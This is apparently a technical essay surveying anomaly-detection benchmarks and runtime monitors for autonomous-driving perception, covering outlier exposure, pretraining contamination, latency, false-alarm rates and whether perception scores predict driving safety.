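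The reply justifies allowing exposure, but not counting a cow as unknown for a detector that has trained on cows, because the test is meant to predict how a detector will handle the next object nobody thought of. A benchmark could allow any stand-in objects, require a list of their classes, and score listed and unlisted classes separately. If a detector finds both equally well, the objectness defence is right. OpenAD already separates object categories this way for ordinary training data.

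A yes-or-no column for outlier data isn't enough, because papers can classify the same method differently. Chan and colleagues mark SynBoost as needing out-of-distribution data, whereas Shoeb and colleagues mark it as trained without outlier exposure. They probably disagree about the regions of Cityscapes that fit none of the scored classes. SynBoost treats these regions as anomalies during training, a practice that Tian and colleagues count as outlier exposure.

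### What a foundation model has already seen

A foundation model can provide the same exposure without any pasting. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents its training-free method as an advantage over outlier exposure. But the method uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. Those pictures almost certainly included objects such as cows and sofas, even though the detector's developers never showed it any.

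CLIP also makes "unknown" harder to define because, like other open-vocabulary models, it has no fixed list of classes. An engineer can enter the word "mattress" and the model will try to detect one. For such a model, an object is unknown if nobody entered a word for it or the model never learned the word, and neither depends much on the 19 classes of Cityscapes.

The same difficulty affects tests with degraded images. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather, was unfamiliar to models trained on clean pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with similar defects. Models trained on such collections score well on ImageNet-C, but the score doesn't show whether they can cope with new kinds of defects or have simply seen these before. For a carmaker, it is an advantage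 if the model has seen fog, but a good score in fog isn't evidence of how the model would handle a condition that the web doesn't contain.

Li and colleagues built a replacement for ImageNet-C with six distortions that hardly occur online, such as images assembled from small tiles of other pictures. As evidence that it is less familiar, they report that models do worse on it. This is weak evidence, because the researchers adjusted the hardest level of each distortion until either people or one of the models could only guess. They also report a more convincing measurement, that the distance between its image features and those of LAION is about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. But cars will never see a street assembled from tiles, and a test designer who wants conditions that are absent from the web may have to accept ones that don't occur on the road either.

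A foundation model's training data may also include the test images. Chan and colleagues collected the anomaly track's images from the web and offer them for download, but keep the labels private. Private labels are a good defence against ordinary training, but a poor one against a model like DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. A team that uses DINOv2 can't easily rule out that its training data included some of the test images.

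Methods for detecting this kind of contamination are more developed for language models. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) gave models a few examples from a dataset and measured how their confidence on the rest of it changed. Confidence usually rose if the dataset was new to the model, but could fall if the model had memorised it. They found strong evidence of memorisation in downloadable models whose makers don't disclose the training data. The method needs a model that accepts examples along with its input, which an ordinary segmentation network doesn't. Even a version for images would only detect memorisation of the test images, which is the lesser problem, since a model can learn to recognise elephants from other images.

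Pretraining doesn't explain all the differences in scores, however. PixOOD and the entropy detector in the survey's experiment both use DINOv2, and neither had outlier exposure, yet PixOOD's AP on the obstacle track is 88.90 and the entropy detector's is 42.73. How a method uses the features evidently matters a great deal. DINOv2 also didn't improve every score. Maximized Entropy scores 81.51 on the obstacle track with DINOv2 and 85.07 in its original form, although the original also had an extra step that removes false alarms. On LostAndFound, the DINOv2 version is ahead by 7.5 points.

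### Forbid, declare, separate or permit

A benchmark can treat pretraining in four ways. The strictest is to forbid it. OpenOOD v1.5 comes closest, since the classifiers in its main comparison train only on the stated set of familiar images. It evaluates CLIP and DINOv2 as an explicit exception. DINOv2 with a simple classifier on top beat a conventionally trained network of the same design in every detection test. CLIP was much better on unknown images that differ strongly from the familiar ones, but there was no clear result on similar ones.

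A ban on foundation models would be hard to define for driving. Segmentation networks usually started from weights trained on ImageNet long before the term "foundation model" came into use, and ImageNet's classes include elephants, tractors and grand pianos. If a rule allowed ImageNet but excluded DINOv2, it would be separating them by size. Excluding both would rule out most of the field.

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan declare only whether a method used outlier data. SegmentMeIfYouCan recommends a network trained on Cityscapes but lets participants choose their own network and training data, so it in effect permits pretraining. Fail2Drive, a test for whole driving systems, also permits it. BRAVO's tracks separated methods by training dataset, but not by pretraining.

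Allowing this is realistic for the same reason as allowing outlier exposure, but it makes results hard to interpret. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) builds on RbA, trains with COCO objects and adds the largest version of the Segment Anything Model. In a table with one column for OOD data, this method and the original RbA would both have a tick, and the added model would not show.

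The best arrangement is probably an open ranking, in which entrants fully declare what their methods have seen and used, plus a second ranking in which every method runs on the same pretrained network. The open ranking would show which complete system works best, and the second would show which underlying idea works best. Some methods, such as RbA, couldn't enter the second because they depend on a particular architecture.

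### Tuning with a few labelled unknowns

Most detectors have settings to choose, such as which layer of the network to read or when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues criticise several earlier papers for using the test's own unknown images to make these choices. This can raise the reported score substantially, even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a detector during training, all with a true AP of 80. On a small test set, their measured scores scatter randomly around 80 with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team reports the best of the 20 scores, it will be about 83.7 on average. On a fresh set of images, the same version would score about 80.

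LostAndFound's test labels are public, so developers can easily fit their methods to the test set. For their own two tracks, Chan and colleagues supply only 10 labelled images for one and 30 for the other, to check that a method runs correctly. They still warn that the community may gradually fit its methods to the benchmark.

Separate validation images solve the problem only if they differ enough from the test images. Blum and colleagues gave Fishyscapes Static a validation set of 30 images whose objects differ from those in the test. But the objects are pasted in the same way in both sets, so a setting that works on pasted objects in validation may also work on them in the test. The real LostAndFound images are a better check, since the validation and test photographs come from different places.

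The Fishyscapes Benchmark also shows how similar tuning and training can be. For a method that compares each pixel's features with stored examples, it used validation images with labelled unknowns to choose the network layer, but its table lists the method as requiring no out-of-distribution (OOD) data. For one version of Embedding Density, it used such images to calculate how much weight each layer should get, and listed that version as requiring OOD data. The main difference was the number of values to fit. The extra information didn't always help. On Fishyscapes Static, the weighted version had an average precision of 57.2, against 62.1 for a version that took the lowest value over the layers.

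### Methods too slow for a car

A detector that has seen only permitted data may still be too slow to be useful in a vehicle. RbA and two other methods near the top of the obstacle track use Swin-L, a network with about 200 million parameters that Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use. They also report that ATTA, which adapts to new surroundings as it runs, nearly doubles the processing time.

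De Martino and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks don't report delay or energy use. They measured PixOOD on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer board for robots and vehicles, with a target of 25 frames per second. Even with the smallest version of DINOv2 and images reduced to 640 pixels wide, the original software took 235 milliseconds per frame (4.3 frames per second), during which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 8 metres.

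Most of the delay came from the last step, which converts features into novelty scores. The original software ran this step on the main processor, one class after another. Moving it to the graphics processor cut the time to 62 milliseconds, and compiling the whole program for that hardware cut it to 13, or 75 frames per second. The first change altered AP by less than 0.15%. A benchmark that excluded slow methods would have excluded PixOOD because of its original code.

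De Martino and colleagues' fast version reaches 75 frames per second on images 640 pixels wide, but their AP of 87.46 on LostAndFound comes from images 2,048 pixels wide. They don't report an AP for the smaller images on LostAndFound. On their railway scenes, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered AP from 43.6 to 39.5 with DINOv2 and from 56.8 to 10.6 with DINOv3. Accuracy and speed describe a detector fairly only if they are measured with the same settings. The timing also excludes loading and preparing the image, and a car's computer runs other tasks at the same time.

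Slow methods still belong in the same table as fast ones, with their measured delay beside the score. A slow detector can search recorded drives for unusual objects overnight, and optimization may later make it fast enough for use in a car. But a detector should be called the best for vehicles only if it ranks first among methods that meet a stated delay limit on stated hardware.

### What OpenOOD v1.5 settled for image classification

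Zhang and colleagues examined the test set-ups of more than 100 papers and found hardly any consistency in the datasets. Their benchmark fixes the datasets and, for the smaller ones, also the network and the length of training. It splits the unknown images into training, validation and test sets that share no classes. The first version of OpenOOD lacked this rule, and some classes appeared in both the training and the test unknowns. According to Zhang and colleagues, this "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". They also removed supposedly unknown test images that showed familiar things, including 1,203 from a single dataset.

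The rule keeps the validation and test classes separate, but it allows both sets of images to come from the same source. For the large ImageNet benchmark, the validation unknowns come from a dataset called OpenImage-O, and the rest of that dataset is one of the five test sets. Tuning on the validation images therefore gives a detector some information about the style of the photographs in that test set, though not about their subjects.

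Driving tests should also keep unknown classes separate from those used in training, but several of OpenOOD's methods for doing this don't carry over. A photograph in OpenOOD has one label, so a program can compare two lists of classes and discard the overlap. A street scene contains hundreds of things, and many of them, such as the bins in Cityscapes, appear in the training images without a label. Driving tests also have fewer types of object to divide. OpenOOD could set aside 800 ImageNet classes as stand-in unknowns for a classifier trained on 200 others. Dividing the obstacle track's 31 object types between training, validation and test would leave about ten for each.

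OpenOOD's timings aren't a guide to how fast a method would run in a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues timed the processing of 200 small images at once, while a car has to process each large frame as it arrives. They plan to include object detection and segmentation in a second version.

The benchmark has no results for outlier exposure on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and is its largest set of familiar images. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect outliers that don't overlap with the test data. Such overlap is much harder to avoid with foundation models.

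### A declaration of resources

A common form would help even where a benchmark bans nothing. The teams don't know the hidden test objects, so they can't say which ones overlap with the classes they used. If each team lists those classes, the organisers can identify the overlap and publish separate scores for exposed and unexposed types. The right-hand column is filled in for an imaginary detector.

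| Resource | What the team states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | Every labelled dataset used in training | Cityscapes, 2,975 images, 19 classes |
| Stand-in unknowns | Source, list of classes and method of insertion, including any use of unlabelled regions | COCO, 60 classes (list attached), cut out and pasted; unlabelled Cityscapes regions not used |
| Pretraining | Each pretrained network, its version, and what its makers disclose about its data | DINOv2, smallest version, not retrained; no text input |
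| Tuning | Images with labelled unknowns, the choices made on them, and the number of settings tried | 30 validation images; one layer and one threshold; 12 settings |
| Familiar classes | mIoU before and after training on unknowns | 80.1 before, 79.4 after |
| Computing | Parameters, hardware, image size and delay per frame, at the settings that produced the submitted scores | 25 million parameters; Jetson AGX Orin; 896 pixels wide; 31 ms including image loading |

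## Should a monitor be judged on novelty or on errors?

Many runtime monitors are novelty detectors with a threshold, and researchers usually test them by checking whether they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong test and that researchers should instead count how many of the model's errors the monitor catches.

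### The case for counting errors

Their argument starts from the purpose of a monitor, which is to stop wrong outputs before the rest of the system acts on them. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts every input inside the scope and rejects every input outside it. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection.

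A monitor that detects novelty will reject some correct outputs, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image. It will also miss some errors, because a model can be wrong about an image that closely resembles its training data. For new classes, though, novelty always means an error. A network without a class for kangaroos, for example, can't label one correctly.

The last premise is that nobody has defined where "in distribution" ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1 to 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These figures give no reason to start calling the images out of distribution at one step rather than another. Even ordinary test images differ somewhat from the training images, so strictly speaking only the training images are certain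 to be in distribution.

How many errors a perfect novelty detector catches depends on where the tester draws the line between familiar and OOD images. Suppose the classifier gets 63 of 1,000 images wrong at factor 1 and 196 of 1,000 wrong at factor 2. If factor 2 counts as OOD, the detector rejects all the brighter images, which catches 76% of the errors but also discards 804 correct answers. If factor 2 counts as familiar, the detector rejects nothing and catches no errors.

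Guérin and colleagues conclude that tests should score monitors on errors, and should include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This doesn't require new monitors, since most existing ones can be scored on novelty or on errors.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

To check whether the difference matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues took three sets of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes that make a network fail. They tested each of the 27 pairings with two networks, giving 54 scenarios.

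They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which is easy when the tester knows which dataset each image came from. Even on new classes, which should suit it best, the detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors across scenarios. It missed more on the altered images and the attacks, and also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every novel one. If half the images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 93% of the errors. If 1% are novel, it catches only 13%, because most errors occur on familiar images. A car probably encounters mostly familiar things, so the experiment may well understate the problem. However, an error on an unknown object in the lane could be worse than a typical error on a familiar one.

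They then compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether they counted detected errors or detected novelty. A monitor called Outside-the-Box stores the range of internal feature values seen in training and flags inputs whose values fall outside it. Its recall was clearly the highest for errors, but not for novelty. Someone who wanted to miss as few errors as possible could have chosen the wrong monitor by using the novelty scores. The images were small and had one label each, so the ranking itself may not hold for street scenes.

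The argument also applies to fitting a monitor. Training images that the network gets wrong are poor examples of safe input, so Guérin and colleagues removed them before fitting Outside-the-Box. Its average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Errors need labels and a definition

Guérin and colleagues consider errors easy to count because labelled datasets exist. But a company with a million recorded kilometres has usually labelled only a small part of them. It can find the snowy drives from weather records, but somebody has to outline the cars and pedestrians in them before it can count what the perception system missed.

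An error is also harder to define for an object detector than for a classifier. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin (2026), tested monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They accept a predicted box only if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is at least 0.7. They count the whole image as wrong if the model misses the runway or adds a false one. This works when each image has one runway. In a street with forty parked cars, almost every frame would count as wrong because of an error on some distant car. The designers of a driving test therefore also have to choose which errors matter.

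Another difficulty is that the scope depends on the model. After retraining, the model makes different errors, so testers have to score every monitor again. Monitors' scores on different models aren't comparable either, because a weak model may make many errors that are easy to catch. A novelty test depends only on the training data and the test images, so it can stay the same when the model changes. A benchmark could test all monitors on the same published model, but their ranking might change with the next model.

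Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that most novelty detectors measure novelty, because many of them measure how unsure a classifier is about which known class to choose. ImageNet photographs that show several familiar objects also make a classifier unsure, and such detectors could hardly tell them from photographs of new classes (AUROC about 0.6). Training a classifier to detect novelty can also cause errors. In one experiment, outlier exposure reduced a classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that, for mild changes in appearance, a model that still classifies images correctly may be more useful than a detector that flags them as novel.

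Dario and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary. Their ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the declared limits. Their novelty monitor checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges, and their error monitor looks for unusual features inside the model. They scored all three on errors, over 2,212 images:

| Monitor | Images with an error that got through | Images wrongly rejected |
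|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD monitor | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Novelty monitor | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error monitor | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The novelty and error monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the error monitor wrongly rejected less than half as many images. The novelty monitor did better on artificially degraded images. In medium fog, the model was wrong on 26% of the images. The novelty monitor reduced this to 6% and the error monitor only to 20%, but the novelty monitor also rejected four fifths of the images that the model had got right.

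A novelty detector can therefore do well in a test that counts errors. Guérin and colleagues' argument is about what the test should count, so developers can still use any signal that catches errors.

### Alarms before the car leaves the road

When a network steers a car directly, the right steering angle for a new frame is usually unknown, and several angles may be fine. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by letting the network drive in a simulator and counting a failure when the car hit something or left the road. The simulator records both automatically, so nobody has to label frames.

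The monitor SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on normal driving, it rebuilds familiar views well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image is its novelty score. SelfOracle thus detects novelty, but it was tested on whether it could predict failures. The test had 72 simulated runs at up to 30 mph, most of them with rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle. An alarm counted only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure, to leave time for a driver or a backup system to react.

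The best version caught 77% of the failures. The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving alongside this figure, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that setting. A stricter threshold lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.2% and the share of failures caught to 56%. In the runs with changed weather or light, only 28% of the alarms at the looser setting came before a failure.

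Requiring SelfOracle to warn earlier hardly hurt its results, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They suspect this was because the weather on the test tracks had altered the images long before the car crashed. If so, SelfOracle was partly detecting bad weather, and would also raise alarms on a snowy road that the car could handle.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the same simulator and 265 failures in which the car left the track. They checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. Earlier work had found three seconds sufficient at 30 mph, when the car travels about 40 metres in that time. Some of the failures happened in familiar sunny conditions because the researchers who recorded them had deliberately used faulty networks to drive the car.

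Grewal and colleagues tested two measures of uncertainty. One is the disagreement among the steering angles of an ensemble. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. The table shows their F3 score, which combines precision and recall but gives much more weight to recall, averaged over the three warning times:

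| Monitor | Severe weather or darkness | Moderate weather | Faulty network in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| ThirdEye (uses maps of what the network attends to) | 66 | 47 | 84 |

SelfOracle beat the small ensemble in severe conditions but missed many failures in sunshine, where the images looked normal. Guérin and colleagues' argument implies this kind of failure. The small ensemble was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle.

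There are reasons to be cautious about the ensembles' lead. Each monitor used the threshold that worked best for it on these failures. The ensembles were also newly trained networks that drove well, and they scored recordings of other networks driving. They may have disagreed on the faulty runs because the drifting car had an odd view of the road, rather than because of the fault itself. Li and colleagues also raise a theoretical concern that the networks in an ensemble will agree more as the familiar training data grow, even on unfamiliar inputs. The networks in this test had trained on about 32,000 images, far fewer than a carmaker would use.

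*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tested monitors on a small wheeled robot that follows coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres per second. One version of the monitor mirrors each image and checks whether the steering angle reverses, which requires only one extra run of the network. On the robot, the method caught up to 65% of the failures with external causes, such as fog or an obstacle, and up to 100% of those from faulty networks. The test also includes disturbances too mild to make the robot leave its track. These runs are valuable because a monitor that reacts to every novelty will raise false alarms on them, even if it catches every failure elsewhere.

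### Nine detectors on altered images

A benchmark presented in April 2026 returns to scoring single images. It compares nine novelty detectors on simulated and real driving images, altered with three kinds of artificial weather and four adversarial attacks. Detectors that measure the distance to familiar images in a network's feature space did best overall, and those that estimate how common such features are came close behind. Detectors based on reconstruction, like SelfOracle, and those based on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, were less reliable. The result is useful because many researchers still use autoencoder reconstruction for runtime monitoring, according to Hodge and colleagues.

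Ranking detectors on altered images doesn't settle which one a car should use, because every altered image counts as a positive, whether or not the alteration would have changed the steering. A detector that flags light rain gets full credit even if the car drives through it perfectly. The scores also don't show whether an alarm would come early enough before a failure, or how often a detector would interrupt an ordinary drive. Ranking the detectors on the failures in Grewal and colleagues' recordings would be a good next step, because it would include errors on unaltered images.

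### 360 false alarms in an hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. Many papers set the threshold so that 95% of correct outputs pass, which would allow 1,800 false alarms an hour. To raise only one false alarm in ten hours, a monitor that judges each frame separately could wrongly flag only one familiar frame in 360,000.

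Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. If the 360 flagged frames came in three-second bursts, the car would have 12 interruptions in the hour. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without its unit. A rate of one per cent is 36 alarms an hour with one-second windows but 12 with three-second windows. SelfOracle's 4.6% is for windows of about three seconds, which gives roughly 55 alarms an hour, or two to three at the stricter setting.

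Precision in these experiments is a poor predictor of precision on the road because the simulated cars fail so often. Suppose a monitor catches every failure and raises one false alarm an hour. If the car fails 20 times an hour, 95% of the alarms are justified, but if it fails once in 1,000 hours, only 0.1% are. Short tests are also a problem because a monitor with no false alarms in half an hour of normal driving could still average up to six an hour, at 95% confidence.

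Averaging over time removes some false alarms. SelfOracle compares its threshold with the mean of the last $k$ scores:

$$\bar e_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{t-i}$$

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the mean score of the last $k = 10$ frames passes 1.0, and normal frames score 0.4. A flash of sunlight that scores 3.0 for one frame raises the mean only to 0.66, which doesn't trigger an alarm. If the road really changes and every frame now scores 1.5, the mean passes 1.0 after six frames, or 0.6 seconds. In that time the car travels 8 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 120 km/h. Averaging doesn't help when the cause of a false alarm lasts, as with low sun on a wet road.

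Ayerdi and colleagues give recent frames more weight, which shortens the delay. Grewal and colleagues instead use the highest score in each second, because the mean had worked less well in earlier research. Taking the highest score preserves a brief warning but also lets one bad frame trigger an alarm.

### A threshold without examples of the unknown

A developer can set a threshold using normal driving alone. Stocco and colleagues collect the reconstruction errors from normal driving and fit a gamma distribution to them, a skewed curve for positive numbers. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$ and read off the threshold that leaves that share of the curve above it:

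$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

Here $F(e)$ is the share of normal scores that the fitted curve places below $e$. In their example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038, and a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065. The method doesn't require images of snow or lost cargo, but it can't estimate how many failures the monitor will catch.

The chosen false-alarm rate holds only while conditions resemble the normal drives. SelfOracle's 5% setting gave 4.6% false alarms in normal driving, but 11.9% in changed weather or light. Ayerdi and colleagues found that some monitors' scores fitted no standard curve, so they set the threshold at a multiple of the highest score in the training data. This method is simple, but a single strange training frame can raise the threshold.

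*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether examples of other threats help a developer set a monitor's threshold. It scored monitors on errors, using 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and nine threats such as new classes, blur and attacks. Thresholds worked best when the developer had examples of the same threat used in the test. Adding a mixture of other threats gave no advantage over familiar images alone, provided that the developer chose the threshold with a suitable measure. Papers that tune a threshold on one half of the test data and report results on the other half assume knowledge that a car on the road won't have.

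For familiar data alone, Dang and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest g-mean, the square root of recall times the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. This suits their image tests better than driving. A monitor that catches 90% of errors and accepts 90% of correct frames has a g-mean of 0.90, while one that catches 70% and accepts 99.9% has a g-mean of 0.84. But at 10 frames a second, with nearly all frames correct, the first would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour and the second about 36. A driving benchmark would do better to set one limit on false alarms per hour, have each team use normal drives to set its threshold, and then count the failures caught in conditions the team hasn't seen.

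## Does a better perception score mean better driving?

Testing a driving system by letting it drive can take days per model, so researchers mostly score the perception system on its own. They assume that a higher score means safer driving.

### A missed van at 80 metres and at 15

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in the right-hand lane, and its object detector fails to report a van that has broken down 80 m ahead in the left-hand lane. The miss doesn't affect the drive, because the planner wouldn't have braked for that van. The car then moves into the left-hand lane to make a turn. Less than five seconds after the first miss, the van is 15 m ahead, and if the detector still doesn't report it, the car will probably hit it. An ordinary detection score counts each of these misses as one missed vehicle.

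Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use a simple braking rule that makes the difference concrete. The rule ignores anything more than 1.2 m to either side of the car's path or more than 80 m ahead. To stop short of a stationary object at distance $d$ inside that corridor, a car at speed $v$ needs a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The car slows down if $a$ is at least 1.0 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². The van requires no braking when it is in the other lane, but 6.4 m/s² when it is 15 m ahead in the car's own lane. If the detector finds it half a second later, only 8 m remain and the car would need 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on dry asphalt.

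Most frames are more like the first miss than the second. Pham Cong and colleagues applied the rule to recordings from three driving datasets, once with images 960 pixels on the long side and once with 320-pixel images and a cruder distance estimate. Both versions led to the same action in 79% to 93% of frames, depending on the dataset. Only 10% to 24% of frames required any braking.

A brief miss may be harmless even in the car's own lane. The tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, can keep tracking an object for a while after the detector loses it. In simulations, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that detectors missed a deliberately altered stop sign in up to 71% of frames, but the car never ran the sign because the tracker had always picked it up before the car reached its braking distance (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*,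 2023).

Later frames can make up for a missed detection only if the misses are scattered. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second has 90% recall on vans, so it misses them in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same van for a whole second is one in ten billion. If they all come from a few vans that the detector never finds, perhaps because the vans are dark and the street is unlit, the chance is one in ten, even though recall is still 90%.

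Unfamiliar conditions make the second pattern more likely. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model trains on shuffled frames from many trips, whereas a vehicle usually encounters one kind of weather per trip. If snow hides pedestrians from the detector, it may do so for the whole drive, and averaging detections over time will not recover the missed pedestrians.

Correct perception doesn't guarantee a good decision. A Waymo car detected a flood and kept driving, and an end-to-end model's steering doesn't necessarily depend on the objects it reports.

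The vehicle's own behaviour can also make its input unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose engineers collect training data by flying it slowly and cautiously. If the drone later flies aggressively, its models of how others react become dangerously inaccurate. Similarly, when a car detects a van late and swerves, its cameras produce unfamiliar images.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot over time, with its learned models inside the feedback loop. They want measures of uncertainty that reflect how an error would affect the robot's decisions. For their drone, missing an unfamiliar species of bird far away matters less than missing a nearby tree. But their paper contains no experiments. All these effects could also exist without changing the ranking of detectors much, because a detector that misses fewer distant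 vans probably misses fewer near ones too.

### Sixteen detectors in the same car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure directly whether better perception scores mean better driving, in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector on drives in the CARLA simulator, saving each one halfway through its 72 hours of training and again at the end. They then tested each of the 16 saved detectors in the same simulated car, on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. The tracker, planner and controls stayed the same, and the simulator supplied the lane's location and the state of the traffic lights.

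Schreier and colleagues averaged each detector's results over the routes and calculated how closely the detection scores followed two driving outcomes:

| Detection measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision (AP) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Displacement of the plan, average over the path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
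| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Displacement of the plan, end point only | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The table ignores plus and minus signs, since a good detector has fewer collisions. Both displacement measures give the distance between the path the planner produces from the true objects and the path it produces from the detected ones.

These high correlations are evidence that component scores are useful. Calculating the scores took about four minutes per detector, while driving the routes took three days, so it would be hard to find a better way to discard poor detectors early.

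They are less convincing as a way to choose between good detectors. With only 16 detectors, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and from 0.47 to 0.92 for the average displacement of the plan, so the order of the measures in the first column is uncertain. Including half-trained detectors also widens the range of quality, which tends to raise a correlation. On the obstacle datasets, rankings of 16 methods agreed well overall but hardly at all among the top nine, and the same could be true of these detectors.

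Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from recordings of the same drives that produced the collisions. This probably also helped the scores predict the driving, because each one describes exactly the scenes its detector had to handle. A published benchmark score comes from a fixed set of recordings made by another car, and would probably predict the driving less well. Schreier and colleagues caution that all their results depend on one planner, and that another planner might react to different errors.

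The best measure also depends on what counts as good driving. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation of AP with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The researchers explain that this weighting favours defensive cars, which complete less of the route. An operator worried only about crashes would therefore choose a different measure from one that also needs its taxis to complete their routes.

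### Steering angles and planned paths

Schreier and colleagues recount more pessimistic findings from earlier studies of models that steer directly. Codevilla and colleagues (2018) found little or no correlation between the accuracy of such models' predictions on recorded data and their driving in CARLA. Haq and colleagues studied a lane-keeping model and concluded that offline tests can't serve as safety tests for steering. A later replication of Haq's study found a closer relationship between offline and online results, which Schreier and colleagues credit to its better methodology. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from how the researchers compared the two.

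Steering error is also an unreliable measure. If a model always turns the front wheels one degree too far left and nothing corrects it, an ordinary car will be about 1.2 m off its line after 20 m. If the error instead alternates between one degree left and one degree right from frame to frame, the car goes almost straight. Both models have an average absolute error of one degree, so studies of models with scattered errors could easily reach the opposite conclusion from studies of models with a constant bias.

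A more recent comparison, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found a stronger link, but for planners. It collected published results for driving models on two benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, which both score the path a model plans or drives, not the objects it perceives. A high correlation between the two benchmarks' scores is therefore not evidence that a perception score predicts how well a car drives.

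NAVSIM is an open-loop test. It takes one four-second plan, replays the recorded traffic around it, and combines five measures:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. The other three terms are time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that crashes can score zero however comfortable it is. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, the model drives 220 short routes in CARLA among traffic that reacts to it. The model receives a driving score, whose rules differ between versions of the test.

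Across the eight models with results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the rank correlation was 0.90. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. DriveSuprim came first on NAVSIM and SparseDriveV2 second, but they swapped places on Bench2Drive, and SafeDrive fell from third to fifth.

Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive fell because Bench2Drive penalised its cautious, slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision measure of the eight models, 99.5, but made less progress than the two leaders. The explanation is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues also write that the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately. The progress measure did predict the driving score better than the collision measure did (0.83 against 0.45), but the collision measure ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, so it barely distinguished the models.

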